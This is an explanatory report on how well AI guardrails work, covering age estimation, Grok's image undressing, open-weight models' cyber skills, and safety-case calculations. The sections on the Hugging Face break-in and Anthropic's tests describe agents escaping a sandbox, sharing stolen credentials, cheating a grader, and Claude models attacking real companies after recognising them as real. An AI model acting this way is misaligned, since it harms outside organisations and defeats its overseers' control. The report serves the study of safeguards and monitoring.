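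These controls work only if a family sets them up and the teenager keeps using the linked account. A teenager who wants privacy can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI banned her. An alert can save a life if a parent responds well, but a false alert exposes a private conversation, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. OpenAI's October and May figures do not measure how often alerts are right or how parents respond. The company said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, although it may refer threats against others.

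Since January 2026 OpenAI has also estimated users' ages, because many children give a false age. Its system uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how they use it. If the system estimates that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies the stricter limits. An adult can remove them by proving their age, for example with a selfie to an outside verification company.

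The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The figure comes from press reporting on an internal measurement, so it may be out of date. There is no equally clear figure for adults whom the system takes for children, but an invented one shows why it matters. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system misjudges 12 per cent of minors and 5 per cent of adults:

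| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 minors | 88 | 12 |
| 900 adults | 45 | 855 |

About a third of the people under the stricter limits would be adults. OpenAI could identify more of the 12 missed children by acting on weaker signs of youth, but it would then restrict more adults. Each restricted adult must either accept a product made for teenagers or hand over a face scan or identity document. This is a small burden for some people, but a serious one for anyone who uses a chatbot to discuss something they have told nobody else.

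An age estimate also does not help protect an adult in crisis. It is most useful for content that is acceptable for adults but not for children, such as sexual roleplay, and least useful where the safe reply is the same for all ages.

### Grok's image editor

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, would readily undress people in photographs. X had just added a button that let anyone edit a picture on the site with Grok. Users asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok did so without needing a jailbreak and posted the results publicly. xAI had advertised Grok as permissive, and months earlier it had given its image generator a "spicy" mode for sexual content.

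The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre is a campaigning organisation that X had previously sued. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and used an AI system to help classify the sample.

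The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Chance alone could move this estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and judging age from a picture adds more error. The researchers also did not look at the prompts, so the total mixes altered photographs of real people with images of invented people and is not a count of victims. The New York Times, using a different method, reached a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

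On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but did not forbid the images, and Grok's separate app remained available. Less than a week later X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

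Reuters then tested the changes. Its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The surge of public posts on X had largely stopped, but the chatbot still made the images in private. The samples are small and the reporters chose the prompts, so these rates are weak evidence of what happens in typical use, but they do show that the new guardrail was far from reliable.

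When the reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined. This is the best evidence that Grok's failure came from decisions at xAI rather than a limit of the technology. An obvious request to undress someone is one of the easier requests to filter, because the photograph and the instruction arrive together and such requests rarely have a legitimate purpose. xAI could have tested the editing button with these requests before launching it.

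Matching files against a database of known child abuse images cannot catch newly generated ones. An image generator therefore needs a classifier to inspect new images, and the classifier will sometimes misjudge a person's age or how revealing a picture is. Neither check applies when people run open-weight image models on their own computers.

From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Until then, the act largely left companies that sold image generation in Europe to decide whether to block such material, although other laws already prohibited much of it.

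## Models and uses that deployment guardrails do not reach

Most guardrails protect a hosted product while customers are using it. They do not cover a model that someone runs on their own computer, or one that its developer is still testing. In both cases, protection depends mainly on decisions the developer makes before release, such as what to leave out of the training data, whether to publish the model's files, and how to isolate and monitor a model inside the company.

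### Why guardrails come off downloaded models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave off the filters and remove the trained refusals with little effort, but testers of recent Chinese models hardly needed to remove anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes its cyber tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not consistently enough to stop the testers. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either.

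A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it is to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This is evidence that hackers are interested in the model, but not that they have used it in successful attacks.

Publishing a corrected version does not solve the problem. A model's guardrails mostly protect other people, so a user who wants to cause harm has good reason to keep using the old version.

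### Four months or seven

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lack of guardrails on open-weight models would matter less if this gap were much larger.

The UK AI Security Institute measured cyber skills separately, using 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network attack it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. It made no special effort to draw out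 the open models' full abilities, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

Other measurements suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be closer to eight. The evidence does not establish whether open models are catching up, but all these estimates put the lag at under a year.

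An average lag can also hide sudden jumps at the frontier. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber capability that the institute had recorded. The institute warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict when open models will match them. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still well behind. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

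But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and nothing happened when an attacker set off an alarm, so a real company should be harder to attack.

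### How a capability becomes cheap

As the cost of building a model with a given capability falls, more organisations can afford to do it, and it takes only one of them to publish the weights. Running a model also gets cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---|---:|
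| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

At the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, though an attacker's real costs could differ. Low prices do not make up for missing skill. V4-Pro got less far in the network attack than an older, mid-sized Claude model. But if a model succeeds occasionally, a low price makes it practical to keep trying.

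By late October 2026, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The code for a fix can become public before users receive the update, and the model worked out from that code how to exploit the flaw. It produced attacks for six Firefox releases. Skilled people could presumably do this already, but $1,000 is affordable for a small criminal group. A hosted model such as GPT-6 Astra refuses to do this kind of work for the public.

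Large open models still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the files would take up 1,400 gigabytes, far more than a gaming computer's graphics chip can hold in memory. Most people who want to run such a model will have to rent computers, and the rental company could check who they are. But the hardware barrier weakens with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models' general performance within a year.

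### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer who cannot keep guardrails on an open-weight model can try to prevent the model from learning the most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text about biological threats from the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the topics used as stand-ins for dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

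The researchers then tried to teach the models the material missing from their training. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, or about 3,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods, which change a model only after its main training.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. The experiment also used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Larger models may be better at working out the missing facts from harmless ones, so the result may not fully apply to them.

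Filtering training data probably carries over even less well to cyberattacks. A biology filter can remove a fairly narrow body of knowledge, but a model learns to find software flaws largely by learning to program, and few developers would give that up. Some developers are deliberately building the skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company then decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access. That gives defenders time to repair some flaws, but many organisations take much longer to install updates.

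Data filtering is therefore promising against biological misuse but doubtful against hacking. It also works only if every developer that publishes a sufficiently capable model adopts it. For hacking, the decision whether to publish a model's weights matters more than filtering.

### The case for publishing the weights

Open release has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. An organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer and adapt it to its own work. A hospital that cannot accept Anthropic's 30-day record of its conversations could use an open model instead. The developer cannot withdraw the model or change it without warning. Outside researchers can examine and alter the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including work at the UK AI Security Institute.

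Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Running an open model also lets defenders investigate malware without the risk that a filter will block legitimate work.

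Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this argument is overstated. He says a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. He would not publish models with dangerous capabilities.

Delangue's argument is stronger for organisations like Hugging Face, whose skilled engineers can repair systems quickly, than for hospitals or small businesses. It is weaker still for biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software update. Most open-weight models raise neither problem because they are far from having the most dangerous capabilities. The benefits of openness are therefore a good reason to publish most models, but not a sufficient reason to publish all of them.

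### The break-in at Hugging Face

Guardrails on a product also cannot prevent harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the Hugging Face break-in to a research model the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

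No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck kept trying and began to look for answers outside their sandbox. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it could access an internal store of software packages, which could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used them to get out of the sandbox. They also used the store as a message board, where they shared discoveries and stolen credentials. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

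Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They also broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. A Hugging Face engineer concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

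The agents gained nothing from this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already found the hidden answer by cheating. They had read a public description of the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the package store. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

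Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Outsiders have not examined them as closely as the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of what OpenAI knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from the company.

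### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six (about 1 in 23,500) in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

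Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out. Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests with Anthropic, had left the machines connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, so Claude initially took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise.

The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs that the systems were real:

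- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
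- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable for the research model, which stopped, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew it was attacking a real company and continued. Anthropic says the results are consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three unplanned incidents can't establish that.

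### Which guardrails were missing

The two companies' reports give a fairly clear account of which protections were in place during the tests:

| Guardrail | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block cyberattacks | Switched off | Switched off |
| Live monitoring | In use elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests | Absent |
| Instructions to the model | Generic test instructions instead of the product's | Wrongly stated that there was no internet access |
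| Isolation from the internet | In place, but agents broke through it | Assumed to be in place, but misconfigured |

Both companies had a good reason to switch off the filters. If a filter blocks an attack during a test, the result shows how well the filter works but not what the model can do. Developers need to know the model's full ability because an attacker with a jailbreak may be able to use it, and because it determines how strong the public guardrails have to be.

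The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. A system that only watches an agent and alerts staff does not lower the agent's score. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal programming agents. Anthropic accepts that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A filter on ChatGPT or the public version of Claude could not have prevented either incident, because none of the activity passed through those products. OpenAI's main research model had no public version. Both companies say their product safeguards would have caught the behaviour, and this is probably true, but a filter that blocks hacking would also have blocked the hacking the tests required. The tests needed a safeguard that could distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anyone else.

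Some of the product's other guardrails might have done this. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked systems outside the task, and found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. It also found that Auto-review, a second AI system that checks an agent's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are early, and OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, so the same measures may work less well against a different kind of escape.

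### Isolation and monitoring inside the company

Since July, OpenAI has removed the package store from the environment its agents used. It is moving high-risk work into virtual machines, which separate an agent's code more completely from the computer it runs on. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and a second, independent set surrounds the wider group of computers, so an agent that breaks through the first should still be unable to reach the internet. The company is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these defences.

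OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing with tools. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses what went wrong in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

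When OpenAI replayed the July records, this monitoring gave an early alert. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had studied the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. The September escape was a better test. Isolation failed again, but this time the alert came quickly.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test records continuously and to check its outside partners' systems more rigorously. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions would be easy to add, but GPT-6 Astra occasionally went outside its permitted scope even when its instructions forbade it.

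These measures are well suited to the problem, but nearly all the evidence that they work comes from the companies that use them. Outsiders also have few ways to learn about a model that never becomes a product. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the public might not have heard of OpenAI's research model, and Anthropic might not have searched its records.

### Stolen model files

Someone who steals the files of a closed model can run it as freely as an open-weight model. The thief also gets the model immediately, so defenders lose months of preparation time they would otherwise have had. Developers can protect against theft by limiting who can read the files and how many copies exist.

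The July incident shows why this is difficult. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers and credentials for the service that stores its secret keys. A human intruder with the same access would have been well placed to look for valuable files. OpenAI has since moved the research model's files to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It says it is tightening access to model weights more generally but gives few details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the files are protected.

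A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot AI of doing this to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Securing the model's files does not prevent distillation, so the developer has to detect it on the hosted service, as Anthropic tries to do with one of Fable 5's filters.

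## Whether guardrails reduce harm in the world

Developers can count the requests their guardrails block, but not the harm they prevent. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- **Requests blocked:** the share of harmful requests that a guardrail stops.
- **Capability denied:** how much less a would-be attacker can achieve because of the guardrail, given the other models, websites and books they can still use.
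- **Harm prevented:** the deaths, thefts and other damage that would have happened without the guardrail.

A guardrail can block most harmful requests and still barely hinder attackers. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests on average. Someone who wants to misuse Beam can download it and remove the refusals, so even a rate of 99 per cent would hardly matter to them.

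The three quantities differ least when the output is itself the harm. If an image generator declines to undress a photograph of a classmate, the picture doesn't exist unless the user makes it with another tool. They differ most for weapons, because an attacker who has the right answer still needs materials, equipment and practice. Sometimes the model's help has little effect on whether the harm occurs. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A filter could have blocked the manifesto, but he didn't need one to carry out the stabbing. Blocking the request might still have helped if a reviewer had seen it and warned the police.

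### Why prevented harm is hard to observe

To measure what a guardrail prevented, a researcher would have to know what the same people would have done without it. A developer's logs don't show this. In them, a criminal who gives up after two refusals looks much like a curious user who lost interest, and a criminal who moves to another company's model stops appearing.

For common crimes such as fraud, researchers could compare losses before and after a company changes its guardrails, though many other things would change at the same time. This doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose that a type of attack would happen once every 20 years on average without guardrails, and that guardrails halve the rate. The chance of no attack in five years is then 78 per cent without guardrails and 88 per cent with them, so five years without an attack would be very weak evidence that the guardrails worked.

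Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to the pace of development. Companies release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Attackers also change their methods, so a result from one year may not hold in the next.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

Nobody can observe prevented harm directly, so developers have to estimate it, for example with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A developer can argue that its model lacks the skill to help with an attack. Once a model has that skill, the developer has to argue instead that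 guardrails keep attackers from using it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out how to make the second argument. The developer states which attackers and harm the guardrails must protect against, describes the guardrails, tests them, and then uses the combined results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this plan for an imaginary developer. Several of them work at the institute. The attacker they consider is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause harm on a large scale. The developer gets from red-team effort to expected harm in five steps:

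1. Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to obtain the answers, and the developer records how many requests each of them has fulfilled after a given amount of time. An answer scores 0 if it is useless and 1 if it is as helpful as the unguarded model's.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Nobody loses an account during the main test, but red-teamers learn when they would have lost one. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks again.
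4. The specialists estimate how much time novices are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work, both without the AI assistant and with an unguarded version of it.
5. The developer calculates how many novices would still succeed if the guardrails slowed them down by the amount the red team measured.

The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

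Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how novices differ in the time they will spend. Guardrails change p. If a novice can make Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the guardrails takes E(r) extra days in total, then:

p with guardrails (r/Q + E(r)) = p without guardrails (r/Q)

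The novice therefore reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates how much danger the assistant adds by taking R for the guarded assistant and subtracting R for a world without the assistant.

Suppose a project needs 300 answers and a novice can ask for 10 a day. Without guardrails, the project takes 30 days. If getting past them adds 60 days, it takes 90. If half of all novices would spend 30 days on the project but only a tenth would spend 90, the guardrails reduce the number who get all the answers by four-fifths.

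The result depends heavily on whether getting each answer takes new effort. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, as in the UK institute's best-known test, and then keeps working, it adds less than a day to a 30-day project.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

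One assumption, that attempts are independent, fails if somebody publishes a jailbreak, because the guardrails then become weaker for every novice at once. The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing after release, looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and commits to correcting any dangerous change within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the guardrails. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices needed time to complete their projects.

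This reasoning works only for slow projects. The researchers acknowledge that the case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. The reasoning also assumes that the developer can restrict access to the model as a last resort, so it does not apply to open-weight models.

The model also assumes that novices want a fixed number of answers a day and ask a guarded assistant the same questions, in the same order, as an unguarded one, so guardrails only slow them down. It doesn't account for someone who gives up on the assistant and continues with a rival AI system. Counting rival systems as part of the risk that exists without the assistant would make the assistant's own contribution look smaller, but it wouldn't change the total harm.

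The developer measures the red team's effort, but most of the other inputs are specialists' opinions. The specialists estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long novices would keep trying. They also judge whether the test requests are representative and whether the assistant could cause serious harm in ways the tests don't cover. If they overlook a route to harm, good results on the other routes will not reveal it. The red team must be at least as capable and motivated as real novices, so the researchers would pay its members large sums for success.

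Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model. Choosing the most cautious value for every parameter doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer that does so may keep raising false alarms and restrict its product for no benefit.

Even so, the model makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people who accept the same red-team results can disagree about a release because one expects attackers to give up after a week and the other expects them to continue for a year. The model also covers better defences in society, which reduce the damage D or the chance of success p, whereas guardrails increase the time E.

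### One thousand would-be misusers

Switching to another model can matter more than anything a red team measures. In this invented illustration, 1,000 people want to misuse a strong model, which would raise each person's chance of success by 1 percentage point. A share b of them get past its guardrail. Of those it blocks, 60 per cent move to a weaker model without effective guardrails, which raises their chance by 0.8 points, and the rest give up. The expected number of extra successes is:

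1,000 × [b × 0.01 + (1 − b) × 0.6 × 0.008]

If b is 50 per cent, the 500 people who get through produce 5 extra successes. Another 300 switch and produce 2.4, for a total of 7.4. If b falls to 2 per cent, only 20 people get through, and they produce 0.2. But 588 switch and produce 4.7, for a total of about 4.9. Reducing the number of people who get through by 96 per cent therefore reduces expected harm by only about a third.

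The reduction depends on how many people switch and how good the weaker model is:

| What blocked people do | Extra successes if 50% get past | Extra successes if 2% get past | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All switch to a model that adds 0.8 points | 9.0 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 60% switch to a model that adds 0.8 points | 7.4 | 4.9 | 34% |
| 60% switch to a model that adds 0.2 points | 5.6 | 1.4 | 75% |
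| Nobody switches | 5.0 | 0.2 | 96% |

With the original numbers, even a perfect guardrail would leave 4.8 extra successes. Once b is down to 2 per cent, stopping the last 20 people would prevent about 0.1 of a success, while halving the share who switch to another model would prevent about 2.4. At that point, the developer can do little more by improving its own filters, because most of the remaining harm comes through other developers' models.

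The table also shows why guardrails are most valuable while a model is new. If no unguarded model comes close to it, people blocked by the guardrail lose most of the uplift. As open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken less than a year, the 0.2 points in the third row rise towards 0.8. Even if the guardrail works as well as before, it denies attackers less uplift, and the adaptation buffer runs out.

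The illustration treats everyone as equally dangerous, but the 2 per cent who get through are likely to be more skilled or patient than the rest. If each of those 20 people gained 5 points instead of 1, the total would be 5.7 instead of 4.9. On the other hand, the illustration leaves out what a company can learn from blocked requests. If the company reports to the police some of the people who switch, or warns their targets, the guardrail will prevent more harm than the formula suggests.

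### How much AI helps a novice

If both models' uplifts change in proportion, the percentages in the table stay the same, but the amount of harm at stake changes. For example, if the strong model added 10 points instead of 1 and the weaker one added 8 instead of 0.8, there would be ten times as many extra successes in every row that now uses the 0.8-point model.

The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The main measure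 was whether they completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Too few people succeeded in either group to show that AI is useless to novices. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Applied to 6.6 per cent, this is a range of 1.6 to 17 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with no uplift, with the 1-point uplift in the illustration, and with an uplift of 10 points. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

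Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. About 69 per cent of the AI group managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. It put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, but the margin of error includes no improvement. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

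The participants used models from the summer of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and today's models are far more capable. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites this trial when it describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

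On tasks done entirely at a computer, AI helps novices much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems in virology and related subjects, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI answered correctly over 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. On three of four tests, the novices with AI also did better than experts without it. The UK AI Security Institute's result on laboratory plans fits this pattern, and even the low end of its margin of error is a 2.8-fold increase in the odds.

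AI made no clear difference in one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, which the researchers think removed the need to search for it. If they are right, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, and a guardrail makes much less difference to someone who already has it.

What a guardrail can prevent also depends on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. If a novice would fail anyway because they can't keep cells alive, blocking the written instructions doesn't prevent an attack. Blocking them could matter more if AI gets better at teaching practical skills, or if automated laboratories do the work instead.

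Neither study measured the effect of guardrails. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, which was the right choice for measuring the models' full uplift. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on but had no comparison group without them. They report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is weaker than their abstract's claim that most participants reported little difficulty, because the figure would also include anyone who never met a refusal. Many of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, which a filter aimed at weapons might rightly let through.

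A trial could directly measure how much capability guardrails deny people by giving one group a guarded model and another group the same model without guardrails. Both groups could also have an open-weight model, so that blocked participants could switch to it. But the trial would have to be large. If about 6 per cent of people succeed without guardrails and the guardrails halve that, researchers would need roughly 750 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which they call the largest of its kind, had about 77 in each group.

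### Who persists and who switches

The most detailed account of people determined to misuse AI is about Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that the group trains its members in jailbreaking, apparently referring to a 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They said the group used AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosives.

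Foreign operatives ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They handed out laptops and taught commanders to write prompts and jailbreak models. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the ISIS-backed group received paid subscriptions and set up AI teams of 5 to 20 people. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, writes that users "have successfully circumvented some safeguards".

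Unlike the novice in the safety case, these people had money, colleagues and months or years to work, so a guardrail that delays an attacker by a few days would probably not have stopped them. Their attempts were also not independent, because a method shown at one training session could reach dozens of commanders.

According to The Decoder, the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. This suggests that a ban by any one company would have inconvenienced its members without stopping them. It does not show that refusals drove them from one chatbot to another, since people also switch products because of price or habit.

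The harm the chatbots caused is harder to measure. Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional, although some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. In one case, a faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Boko Haram had built bombs and planned attacks for years before chatbots existed, so some of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway.

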